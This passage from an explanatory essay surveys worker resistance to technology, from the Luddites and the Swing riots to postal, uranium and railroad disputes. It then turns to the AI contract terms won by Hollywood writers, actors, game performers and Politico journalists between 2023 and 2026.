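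A labor board found that the post office had soon made changes without the consultation it had promised in the clause, and in 1976 and 1977 workers in several regions struck illegally in response. The board was willing to apply the clause, but its ruling came after the changes and did not remove the new equipment. When the union struck nationally in 1978, Parliament ordered its members back to work, and its president, Jean-Claude Parrot, went to jail for refusing to comply.

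The union kept bargaining over the new technology. Its 1980 contract gave members a paid 30-minute meal break as a share of the benefits of automation, and another strike in 1981 won them protection from electronic surveillance. Neither concession restored the clerks' skilled work.

### The uranium bans

Like the British seamen who objected to nuclear waste, Australian unions opposed uranium on public-safety grounds. They had a much larger movement behind them but still failed to stop the mines. Campaigners had linked Australian uranium to nuclear weapons and to waste that nobody knew how to store. In the mid-1970s the metalworkers' union announced that it would ban work on uranium, which it said "should be left in the ground," according to Ann Arbor District Library's *No Nukes Down Under*. After the first report of a government inquiry into uranium mining, the Australian Council of Trade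 Unions (ACTU), the national federation, joined environmental groups in promising a struggle comparable to the campaign against the Vietnam War, according to Commons Library's *Leave it in the ground*.

In 1977 Australia's opposition Labor Party adopted a policy against mining and exporting uranium. When Fraser's government approved full-scale mining in August, seven of the country's biggest unions declared their opposition the next day. They wanted the ACTU's September congress to impose a total ban, but ACTU president Bob Hawke and his allies voted them down, according to Solidarity's *The 1970s anti-uranium campaign*. The ACTU gave the government two months to hold a referendum. NZPA's *Union ultimatum* listed the threatened sanctions: withdrawing union members from the mines, cutting off supplies and refusing to handle uranium for export. In the meantime, members would honor existing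 contracts.

Fraser held no referendum and won the general election that December, although parties opposed to uranium mining took about half the votes. Early in 1978, dockworkers in the major ports voted 3,486 to 0 to reject all uranium shipments, including those under existing contracts, according to Green Left's *The struggle against uranium enters the labour movement*.

Dockworkers could stop exports by voting unanimously, but they could not stop a company from building a mine. The ACTU's earlier bans applied only to new mines, so the existing mine at Mary Kathleen, Queensland, could keep operating. In February 1981 a meeting of 24 unions agreed to extend the bans to Mary Kathleen and to the supplies and services that mines and mining towns needed. The wider bans would have closed many of the gaps if every union had taken part, but Green Left's *How Labor betrayed anti-uranium movement*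 reports that the mining companies could rely on some unions, especially the Australian Workers Union, to help fill jobs that others refused. Ranger, the largest of the new mines, began production that year.

The Ranger mine began production four years after government approval, but building a mine takes years anyway, and the government also had to reach an agreement with the land's Aboriginal owners. The bans may have delayed the mine or discouraged investors in others, but any effect is hard to separate from these causes.

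Labor won the 1983 election under Hawke. *Why Labor mined uranium* (Adamson, 1999) argues that three successive party leaders flouted the party's uranium policy. Hawke's government approved exports from the huge deposit at Roxby Downs in 1983, and in 1984 the party dropped its general opposition to uranium mining. The most detailed accounts of the bans come from left-wing newspapers that supported them and so emphasize betrayal by leaders. Hawke did oppose a total ban twice, as head of the unions and then as prime minister, but the leaders were also responding to a split among the members, some of whom expected work from the mines.

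Unions continued to impose occasional bans. In 1995 the threat of a ban in Darwin helped delay a shipment from September to early November, according to Flanagan's *Trade unions and the anti-uranium campaign* (1995). When the transport workers imposed a ban, they held up the cargo for 24 hours.

### Why safety attracted more allies than jobs

When workers refuse a machine to save their jobs, outsiders usually bear some of the burden. They pay more for a newspaper, cannot telephone relatives, or wait for Christmas mail, and they get nothing in return. Americans overwhelmingly disapproved of the recording ban in 1942, and Canadians disapproved of the postal strike in 1975. A halt to nuclear dumping, by contrast, burdened the public very little and was meant to protect it. Spanish fishing communities and Pacific islanders could support the seamen without caring about British labor relations.

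Objecting on safety grounds also made it easier for unions to support one another. In a dispute over jobs, one union may gain from another's loss, as when the electricians helped to staff Wapping. No other British union wanted to load radioactive waste, so the seamen, drivers and railway workers had no reason to compete. The government could also answer a safety objection by commissioning a review, which was easier to defend than giving in to a strike.

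A union that refuses work on safety grounds can win allies without being right about the danger, so the same alliance might have formed against something harmless and useful. According to OSPAR, the treaty body for the northeast Atlantic, an international research program in 1995 found no evidence that the dumped waste had harmed the environment and estimated the public's exposure at 0.002% of the recommended limit. Supporters of the ban could reply that leaking drums on the ocean floor are difficult to monitor and nearly impossible to retrieve, which is a sensible reason for caution even if the expected harm is small.

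The two kinds of refusal also led to different rules. Telecom could satisfy the technicians, at least for a time, by testing their system, and the post office could offer job security, so neither employer had to abandon its machines. Because an employer cannot so easily compensate the public for a nuclear risk, campaigners against dumping held out for a ban.

The uranium case shows that strong allies are not enough to make a union ban succeed. Opponents of uranium mining had mass marches, a major political party and a unanimous vote on the docks, more support than the seamen had in June 1983. But uranium was a valuable export, and thousands of people hoped for work in the mines and nearby towns. Ministers could end ocean dumping by finding somewhere to store some drums, but Fraser and Hawke would have had to give up an industry to end uranium mining. The seamen could also refuse the 1983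 cargo without putting anyone out of a permanent job, while the Australian Workers Union had members who wanted to mine uranium, and the companies hired them.

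## How long refusal delayed machines

A historian can measure how long workers delayed a machine only by estimating how it would have spread without their resistance. The recording ban's length of 27 months does not provide that estimate, because radio stations had adopted records years before the ban began.

Historians can estimate how long resistance delayed a machine by looking at places where resistance was weaker. The spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once, reached Lancashire in the late 1760s. Crowds there burned some of the first jennies but soon grudgingly accepted them. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* reports that protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 prevented widespread use until the late 1780s. A simple comparison gives a delay of nearly 20 years. But Lancashire's cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the people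 the jenny displaced, and Somerset had no such boom, so the machine might have spread more slowly there even without the protests.

### A later start, a slower rise and a lower ceiling

New machines tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt them. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

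Here *A* is the share of the work that machines do in year *t*, and *K* is the ceiling that share eventually reaches. The rate *r* sets how fast machines spread, and *m* is the year in which their share reaches half of *K*.

Suppose, in an invented trade, that 1,000 people sort parcels by hand for $50,000 a year each. If they do nothing, sorting machines will take over all the work (*K* = 100%), with *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 10. The sorters could change this curve in three ways:

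- **A later start.** They keep the machines out for three years, after which the machines spread as they would have done. *m* rises to 13.
- **A slower rise.** They win a staffing rule that makes the machines less profitable, so fewer firms buy one each year. *r* falls to 0.4, and *m* rises to 12.5 because the curve still begins at the same point.
- **A lower ceiling.** They win a permanent rule that reserves a fifth of the work for people. *K* falls to 80%.

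| Year | No refusal | Later start | Slower rise | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 18% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 92% | 73% | 73% | 74% |
| 20 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A researcher who counted machines only in year 15 could not tell the three apart. By year 30 the first two no longer have any effect, but the lower ceiling still keeps 200 people at work if someone still enforces the rule.

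The later start makes each job last three years longer on average, which preserves about 3,000 years of work, or $150 million in wages. Comparing this with a royalty requires accounting for interest. At 5% a year, losing a dollar three years later is equivalent to losing 86 cents now, so the delay saves the sorters about 14 cents of every dollar in wages they would have lost to the machines. A royalty of 14% of the wages employers save, paid for as long as the machines run, would be worth the same if it did not itself slow their spread. In general, at an interest rate *i*, a delay of *D* years is worth a permanent royalty of 1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*D*), which is 39% for ten years at 5%.

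This calculation overstates the value of delay, because people who lose one job usually find another. If the sorters could earn $30,000 elsewhere, each year of delay is worth only $20,000 to them, and the equivalent royalty drops to just over 5%. A royalty also lets customers have cheaper sorting immediately. But the sorters receive the benefit of a delay directly in their wages, whereas they must trust somebody to keep collecting a royalty for decades.

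### Collective bargaining by riot

Many of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were not trying to delay new technology, although they are its best-known opponents. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much of the machine breaking of the period "collective bargaining by riot." In Nottinghamshire and the neighboring counties, knitters attacked stocking frames, which had been in use for about two centuries, to make their employers raise wages.

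The knitters worked in scattered villages, mostly on frames they rented from their employers. This made strikes hard to organize, and a hungry neighbor who kept working could easily undermine one. Nobody could work a broken frame, so a few people with hammers could achieve what would otherwise have required most knitters to stop work. The knitters also held ordinary strikes when it suited them. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk reported a strike against a firm whose knitters mostly owned their frames. He thought breaking frames would probably work better against the other firms, which owned theirs.

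In Griffin's account, the campaign began more gently in February 1811, when knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed wires that the frames needed and left them in churches. This was almost a labor moratorium, since the employers could have had the frames working again by agreeing to terms. They refused, and on March 11 a crowd broke about 60 frames. Two weeks later a public meeting resolved to restore the old rates of pay. When the attacks resumed that November, one group destroyed a hosier's wide frames but left his standard frames alone. Employers were using wide frames to make cheaper goods with lower-paid women.

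Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, wanted to stop the shearing frames that threatened to replace them. In the spring of 1812 they broke so many frames around Huddersfield and Leeds that within a fortnight most of those outside the largest mills were out of action, including some that their owners had disabled. But the largest mills could afford guards. On April 12 the defenders of a mill at Rawfolds drove off an attack, and two Luddites died. The government made frame breaking a capital crime and, by Hobsbawm's count, deployed 12,000 troops. Organized attacks soon ended. They may even have helped the big mills, since small workshops had been the most vulnerable.

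Wiltshire's shearmen, who did the same work, had achieved more ten years earlier. In 1802 they combined a strike with arson against clothiers who used gig mills, which raised the nap of the cloth before shearing, or shearing frames. Griffin reports that only the keenest innovators adopted either machine for several years. Hobsbawm quotes a complaint in an 1816 petition that Trowbridge had none of the machines during the war with France but was now getting more every day. That suggests a delay of perhaps a decade in one town. The shearmen were few, skilled and well organized, and even after some mechanization they kept much of their control over who could do the work.

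Most trades were less lucky in their timing. Hobsbawm points out that employers tended to buy machines when business was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time a slump made people angry enough to resist, the employers had trained new operators. The machines were already spreading quickly, and wrecking a few could do little to slow their adoption.

### Threshing machines after 1830

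Farm laborers were poorer and worse organized than the shearmen, but they probably delayed a machine for longer. Laborers threshed crops by beating them with a flail to separate the grain from the husk, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 men in Kent began destroying these machines. The first offenders received only four days in jail, which encouraged others, and the attacks spread across southern and eastern England. They became known as the Swing riots, after the signature "Swing" on threatening letters to farmers. Randall (2009) reports in *Captain Swing* that local historians have since found 539 incidents of threshing-machine breaking.

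In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They found mentions of the machines in agricultural surveys and in farm advertisements and manufacturers' customer lists printed in 60 regional newspapers between 1800 and July 1830. They then compared the machines' locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

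That comparison could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or some other factor may have made some parishes both more mechanized and more restless. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a cause of adoption unrelated to unrest, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, but had been equally riotous before 1830.

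Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots from 1830 to 1832, using only the differences in machinery that soil could explain. A simple comparison with controls such as population density gives fewer than 0.4. They attribute the gap partly to poor records, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had one advertised in a newspaper. If newspapers missed the same share of machines everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the larger estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The soil-based estimate also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines, though wheat districts may have differed in other ways, such as how much winter work they offered. The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is still strong.

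The link was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, which suggests that laborers who could leave for a factory had less reason to riot. The published article does not show whether riotous parishes adopted machines later than peaceful ones, because its count of machines stops in July 1830, a month before the first attack. If fear of unrest had already discouraged some farmers from buying machines, a comparison starting in 1830 would miss that earlier delay.

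The evidence for the years after the riots is less systematic. Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that many farmers put their machines away to placate the laborers or obey their landlords. Some had left them outside for the crowds to destroy. So many magistrates recommended giving up the machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind them that machines deserved the same protection as other property. Griffin considers the riots' greatest success to be that threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the early 1840s.

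Part of that decade's delay had another cause. Rural southern parishes had more laborers than work in winter, and local taxpayers, including the farmers, had to support the unemployed. A farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine might end up paying for both the machine and the men's relief. Collins finds that machines spread faster after 1835 as farms needed more labor, and faster still after 1850, when people were leaving the countryside. The 1834 poor law may also have helped machines spread by encouraging farmers to create work. On this view, many southern farmers would have had little reason to use a threshing machine in the early 1830s even if nobody had rioted.

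Hobsbawm thought it impossible to separate the laborers' contribution to the delay from the farmers' own reluctance. But the labor market was much the same in 1831 as in 1829, so the riots better explain why farmers suddenly stopped using machines they had already paid for. Labor demand better explains when the machines returned. Even then, some cautious farmers threshed only their wheat by machine and kept using the flail for barley. By 1880 machines threshed nearly all British grain, so the riots had not limited their eventual spread.

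If the riots did delay the machines by a full ten years, the delay was worth as much to the threshers as a permanent royalty of 39% of the wages the machines saved, assuming 5% interest and no other winter work. West Coast dockworkers in the 1960s got at most 22 cents of each dollar their employers saved, and only for a few years. But the courts executed 19 people for their part in the riots and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The delay also meant less grain for the public, because machines got more out of the same crop, perhaps 10% more by one estimate that Collins quotes.

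### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

American railroad firemen earned wages on diesel locomotives for decades without noticeably delaying their adoption. On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and tended the boiler. A diesel requires neither task, but in 1937 the railroads and the unions signed a National Diesel Agreement that provided for firemen on diesels. Emergency Board No. 154, a presidential panel, could not discover what the railroads had received in return, if anything (*Report to the President by the Emergency Board*, 1963).

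This staffing rule made diesels more expensive to run, but railroads bought them anyway and had completely replaced steam by about 1959. Diesels evidently saved enough to cover the extra wage. The rule did delay smaller crews, which the railroads began to demand in November 1959, after the change from steam was complete.

The railroads and the unions were closer than their public quarrel about paying people to do nothing suggested. The railroads accepted that most of a fireman's remaining work on freight trains was necessary, including watching the left side of the track, passing on signals and spotting faults in the engine, but argued that other crew members could do it. They did not object to firemen on passenger diesels, which would otherwise have had only one person in the cab. The unions hinted that a significant number of jobs on short daytime runs could be cut.

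Emergency Board No. 154 proposed to abolish firemen's jobs mainly by attrition. When one became vacant, the railroad could leave it empty unless a union showed that doing so would endanger safety or overburden the rest of the crew. Firemen with at least ten years' service would keep their rights to the work. Most regular firemen with less service would keep theirs until the railroad offered them a comparable job.

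The parties still failed to agree, and a strike would have stopped trains on 92% of the country's track. On August 28, 1963, Congress sent the dispute to arbitration through *Public Law 88-108* (1963). Congress had never before imposed arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, according to Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report*. The arbitrators issued their award on November 26, and The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that it would eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs. Both union members of the arbitration board dissented. The arbitrators sent the parties back to negotiate, railroad by railroad, how many other people a train needed, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964).

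Even this did not end the rule. In 1967 a federal appeals court held that any new run created after the award fell under the 1950 version of the diesel agreement and so needed a fireman. Judge Leventhal of the same court was still handling disputes over what that meant later on. In 1985 another presidential panel decided that diesels could run safely without firemen. It recommended ending the remaining 5,000 or so jobs by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

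By then the rule had lasted 48 years in one form or another, although it covered far fewer jobs after 1963. Not all of that time counts as delay, because the railroads would have kept some firemen anyway. They also promoted firemen to engineer, and the 1963 panel warned that without firemen they might need a new way to train engineers. After the job ended, pay scales gave engineers an extra $6 a day for running without a fireman where the 1950 agreement would have required one.

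### A computer in Calcutta

In the mid-1960s, India's state-owned Life Insurance Corporation planned to put a computer in its Calcutta offices, as it was doing in Bombay. Employees who feared for clerical jobs kept watch at the building to stop the installation, and the corporation eventually gave up the plan. The contrast with Bombay suggests that the union made a difference in Calcutta. It is much harder to say how far the wider campaign against office automation held back the country, because India also restricted imports and was short of the foreign currency to buy computers.

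### Postponing the gains or sharing them

Economists disagree about whether such delays help workers in the long run. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued each side at different times. Griffin recounts that Cobbett told the Luddites in 1816 there could be no solid objection to machinery, because employers would spend the wages they saved on other work. After the Swing riots, he argued that it was better for laborers to thresh than to do "useless work with half a belly-full" while horses and machine makers did the threshing.

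Joel Mokyr and Carl Benedikt Frey are closer to the younger Cobbett. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr treats resistance by people with a stake in old methods as one of the main reasons technical progress has so often stalled. Britain industrialized partly because its government usually took the innovators' side. Hobsbawm, whose sympathies were with the machine breakers, agreed that the innovators won through state power. Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), concedes that the Luddites had good reason to object, because British wages lagged far behind output for decades. But their descendants became much richer, and would have waited longer for that wealth if the Luddites had won.

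In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. They argue that employers can choose between machines that replace workers and machines that make them more useful, and that the choice depends on who has power. By this argument, unions that resist a machine can delay it, push employers toward a different one, or make them share the gains from it.

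The threshing machine fits Mokyr and Frey's account better. Laborers held it off for years, but farmers eventually bought machines that did the same job. The riots did bring some other gains. They prompted many landowners to rent small plots to laborers, and Caprettini and Voth cite research connecting the unrest to the parliamentary reform of 1832. The diesel firemen shared in the gains from the new engines by drawing wages on them for decades, but they did not change the engines. Workers have more rarely redirected a technology. Australia's telephone technicians came closest when they made their employer test a system the technicians had designed.

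Voth prefers to allow the machines and compensate the people who lose by them. He told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs. For the hypothetical parcel sorters, compensation can be the better bargain because a modest royalty may be worth as much to them as a three-year delay and costs the public less. But someone has to make those who gain from the machines pay for it. By 1830, farmers had used threshing machines for decades without sharing the savings with the threshers, who had no union or vote with which to demand a share.

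## Strikes and contracts over AI at work since 2023

Hollywood's writers and actors resisted a new technology much sooner than England's threshers had. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, they struck over generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech from patterns in existing work. Pay mattered to them at least as much as AI. The strikes shut down most American film and television production but probably delayed AI very little, because the studios had barely begun to use it. The lasting result was a set of contract terms on AI, which the unions had to renegotiate in 2026.

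### Paying writers as if the AI draft did not exist

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of unions that bargain together, went on strike on May 2, 2023. It wanted to keep AI from writing or rewriting scripts and to stop anyone from training AI on its members' work. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, had offered only annual meetings about new technology. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* dates the tentative agreement to September 24. The 148-day strike formally ended three days later.

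According to the full text in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), AI is not a writer under Article 72, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material," the contract's term for writing that earns a fee and a credit. A studio may still generate a screenplay with AI and hire someone to fix it, but it must tell the writer where the screenplay came from and pay as if the writer had started from nothing. The clause is therefore less sweeping than the guild's statement to its members that under the new contract "AI can't write or rewrite literary material."

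In an example included in the contract, a company gives Writer A an AI-produced screenplay and asks for a rewrite. Writer A gets the full minimum fee for a screenplay, plus the supplement for writers who start without assigned material, instead of the lower rewrite fee. The AI draft also can't reduce Writer A's credit. If the company then hires Writer B to revise the result, Writer B gets only the ordinary rewrite fee, because Writer A's draft is a person's work.

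Generating a draft with AI therefore doesn't reduce the minimum fee a studio owes the first writer. The rule works much like the newspaper printers' reproduction requirement, except that the screenwriter's work is useful.

Article 72 does not expressly prohibit a studio from filming a script that no person wrote. Copyright may be a better deterrent, because American law does not protect work without a human author, and a studio without copyright in its film cannot stop others from copying it. The studios were aware of this risk, since they kept the right to reject any use of AI that might endanger their copyright. They probably gave up little by accepting the rule in 2023, just as publishers had given up little under the Linotype rule while printers were the best operators.

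Writers can use AI if the company consents, and they are still entitled to the usual pay and credit. A company can't require them to use a program that writes, but it can require them to use one that checks for plagiarism. A writer quoted by LAist described the consent clause as "us being open to the future," but said every writer he knew loathed the technology.

The 2023 contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. Because AI is not a writer under the contract, a studio can't use it to fill one of those places.

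The contract did not settle whether AI could be trained on writers' scripts. Each side reserved its legal rights, including the guild's right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful. But studios own the copyright in most of the scripts they commission, so few screenwriters can sue an AI developer themselves. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work and to "come off the sidelines," according to the guild's magazine, *Written By*. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. The guild was still filing court briefs on training in October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's guide for members.

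### Consent and pay for digital replicas

The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike against the same studios on July 14, 2023, and ended the strike on November 9, after 118 days. The union's main concern about AI was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's face, body or voice. Background actors feared that a studio would scan them once, pay them for the day and use the copy indefinitely.

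Under the 2023 contract, a studio that made a replica of an actor during a job generally needed the actor's consent, with a reasonably specific description of how it meant to use the replica. It also had to pay the actor for the number of days the same work would have taken in person, so using a replica could save the studio money on sets and travel but not on the actor's basic pay.

The contract had large exceptions. Studios could alter a performance without further consent if they stayed within what the actor had performed or the script required. They could also use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking. Actors who had made their own replicas could refuse to license them, but the contract set no minimum price. For a wholly synthetic performer, one that AI creates without copying any recognizable person, the studio only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

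The deal was more controversial among actors than among writers. About 78% of the actors who voted approved it, compared with 99% of the writers.

### The video-game strike

SAG-AFTRA's video-game strike, which began on July 26, 2024, was more directly about AI. The union and the large game companies had already agreed on most other terms, including pay, but they still disagreed about which performers would get protection from AI, especially those whose movements the companies recorded to animate characters. The companies wanted to treat some of those recordings as data rather than performances.

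The strikers had less leverage than Hollywood's actors. A game can take years to make, so its producers may have time to postpone recording. A side letter to the old contract also exempted many games already in production. Some companies hired non-union performers, and others released new material in which familiar characters were silent or had different voices. Meanwhile, the developers of more than 100 other games signed agreements accepting the union's AI terms and could keep working. Like Decca's early settlement with the musicians, these agreements kept members employed and showed that companies could operate under the union's terms.

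The union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025, after almost 11 months, and 95% of voting members approved the contract in July. The contract gave performers an immediate raise of about 15% and further raises of 3% a year. It requires companies to get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, which bars companies from generating new material with their replicas.

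That last term protects the union's ability to strike again. A voice replica can deliver lines written during a strike, whereas the record companies' stockpile in 1942 could not include new songs. Without that term, performers who agreed to a replica would be helping to create their own replacements for the next dispute.

SAG-AFTRA also won AI terms without a strike. Its 2025 contracts for commercials require 48 hours' notice before a performer works on creating or using a replica, according to DLA Piper (2025).

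### What survived the first renewal

The writers' contract expired on May 1, 2026. Negotiators reached a new one within weeks of starting talks (Fortune, 2026), and nobody went on strike. Members ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The contract runs until May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual.

The WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026) kept every AI protection from 2023 and added one on training. If a company sells an outside business a license to train a commercial AI system on members' scripts, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any."

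This duty covers only paid licenses to unaffiliated businesses, and only for systems that the public can use and that create new material. A studio owes no notice under this paragraph if it trains its own model or lets a sister company use its scripts. A studio that does owe notice must discuss payment but doesn't have to pay anything. Notice still has some value, because writers can't demand a share of a deal they don't know about. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* observed that the guild's summary was fairly light on AI, the issue most likely to become more difficult over the next four years.

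There is little sign that the guild traded away its AI terms. The main problem in the talks was the guild's health fund. According to the WGA's summary, the companies agreed to add a projected $280 million over four years. In exchange for a sounder fund, writers accepted higher premiums and stricter eligibility rules. Minimum fees rose by only 1.5% in the first year. The guild also extended its staffing rule to more streaming and pay-television programs, which will have to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner.

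The actors changed more of their AI terms. They reached a tentative deal on May 2, and Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voting members approved it. It too lasts four years, until June 30, 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists many of the new terms alongside the old ones.

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
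| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the studio did not make | Consent needed, with pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
| Altering a performance to fit the script | No further consent needed | The script must be one the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene |
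| Making a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | Protection unclear | The same protection as for a scan |
| Casting a synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a fixed timetable, plus a test of whether the synthetic adds enough value |

Residuals are payments for reusing a film or program. Without the change on scripts, a studio could have written new pages after filming and claimed that its alterations stayed within the script. The change on dubbing withdrew a permission the union had given in 2023.

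The new contract also bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor would have the right to refuse the work. A studio could presumably still finish a film it had already shot, since small alterations within the script do not need consent. The rule is weaker than a complete ban, but it makes stockpiling replicas for use during a strike much less useful.

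A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's terms, including arbitration. The musicians' union protects its royalties in a similar way.

Actors got the same notice about training licenses as writers, with the same gaps, so both unions ended up with a right to information about training. Both also kept the terms they had won in 2023 on the use of AI in production, and the actors added substantially to theirs. The actors' annual raises fell to 3%, from 7% in the first year of the previous contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. But the 2023 raise had followed a long strike and high inflation, so the smaller one is weak evidence that actors gave up wages in exchange for the AI terms.

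### The Tilly tax

The actors were expected to ask for something much closer to the musicians' royalty fund. In 2025 a production company had promoted Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character, as an actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes a proposal under which any production that used a synthetic performer would pay a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. People in Hollywood called it the "Tilly tax."

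The proposed payment for replacing an actor with a synthetic performer would have been far more expensive for employers than the musicians' small fee on each record. If a role normally paid $20,000, the production would have owed the fund $20,000. Studios could still have saved money on travel and filming, or created something an actor could not perform, but they would not have saved money on the actor's wage. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

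The studios' objection helps explain why unions find it hard to settle early. The Linotype printers got good terms while few machines were in use. An employer who refuses to discuss a technology until it is in use can delay bargaining until workers have less leverage.

Instead of the tax, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances." They said they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the production, compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, the union can ask why a replica of a union member would not be good enough. The rule encourages studios to use replicas, which require the performer's consent and payment, rather than synthetic performers.

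Nobody defined "significant additional value," so an arbitrator may have to. The union expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. Damages can also exceed the wage the studio saved; otherwise, a studio would have little to lose by breaking the rule. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent. That may be true of a cautious studio with a large budget at stake, but a vague test could also become easier to pass as AI improves and audiences get used to it.

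### Notice before a new tool arrives

Most workers who bargain over AI ask for less than the actors did; they want to be told about a system before their employer installs it. In 2018 about 7,700 Marriott hotel workers struck in eight American cities, and settlements gave them up to 165 days' notice of new technology, with retraining or severance for people who lost their jobs. Hotel workers can use the time to bargain, but the employer still decides whether to buy the technology. The East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' procedure is stronger because the employer must certify that it has not bought the technology yet.

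Journalists at Politico tested a notice clause. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect people's jobs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to have human oversight and meet Politico's ethical standards.

Politico introduced two tools without following this procedure. One published live summaries of political events, including the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, with no human editing. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The union first filed grievances that August, but the summaries appeared again during the vice-presidential debate in October.

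On November 26, 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's account, reports that he found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the subscriber reports. In May 2026, the two sides agreed on a remedy under which Politico would shut down the report builder and not bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

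The union won a real halt without a strike, but the report builder stayed in use until about 21 months after the first grievances. Under the contract, Politico could have introduced it after only 60 days' notice if the company had bargained in good faith and provided human oversight.

Part of the ruling may become less persuasive as AI improves. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output," and Politico could answer this in a later case with a more accurate tool. The clause's requirements for notice and human oversight are more durable because they apply however accurate the tool is.

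American unions had another reason to value private arbitration. Columbia Journalism Review reported in early 2025 that President Trump had fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving it without enough members to decide cases. Unions with an AI clause in their contracts could still take violations to an arbitrator, but unions without one depended much more on the board.

Ontario law sends hospital workers' contract disputes to arbitration instead of allowing strikes. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked an arbitration board for a clause requiring hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The board refused because it considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes the award of August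 17, 2026, which covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals.

The union can quote the board's reasoning if a hospital claims that the existing article does not apply to AI, but it did not get notice of every planned use. Canadian arbitrators in such cases generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have agreed to if a strike had been possible, so they are reluctant to introduce new kinds of clauses.

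A few weeks later, more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto got new AI terms by preparing to strike. The university planned to save $20 million through attrition, and job security had become the main issue in the talks. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that the two sides settled at the last moment. The settlement included a letter of intent on AI, which a member of the bargaining team called "the first point on the board." The letter recognizes the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer training and monitor AI's effect on administrative work, but it gives no outright protection against replacement.

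The Toronto staff probably benefited from being able to strike, which the hospital workers could not do. But the university agreed only to a statement of intent, and the hospital workers wanted a binding duty, so the comparison does not show that a strike would have won them their clause.

### A human in every truck

Truck drivers have even less chance of stopping driverless trucks by refusing to work, since the trucks can run without them. The Teamsters, their main American union, have instead asked state legislatures for what is in effect an industry-wide staffing rule.

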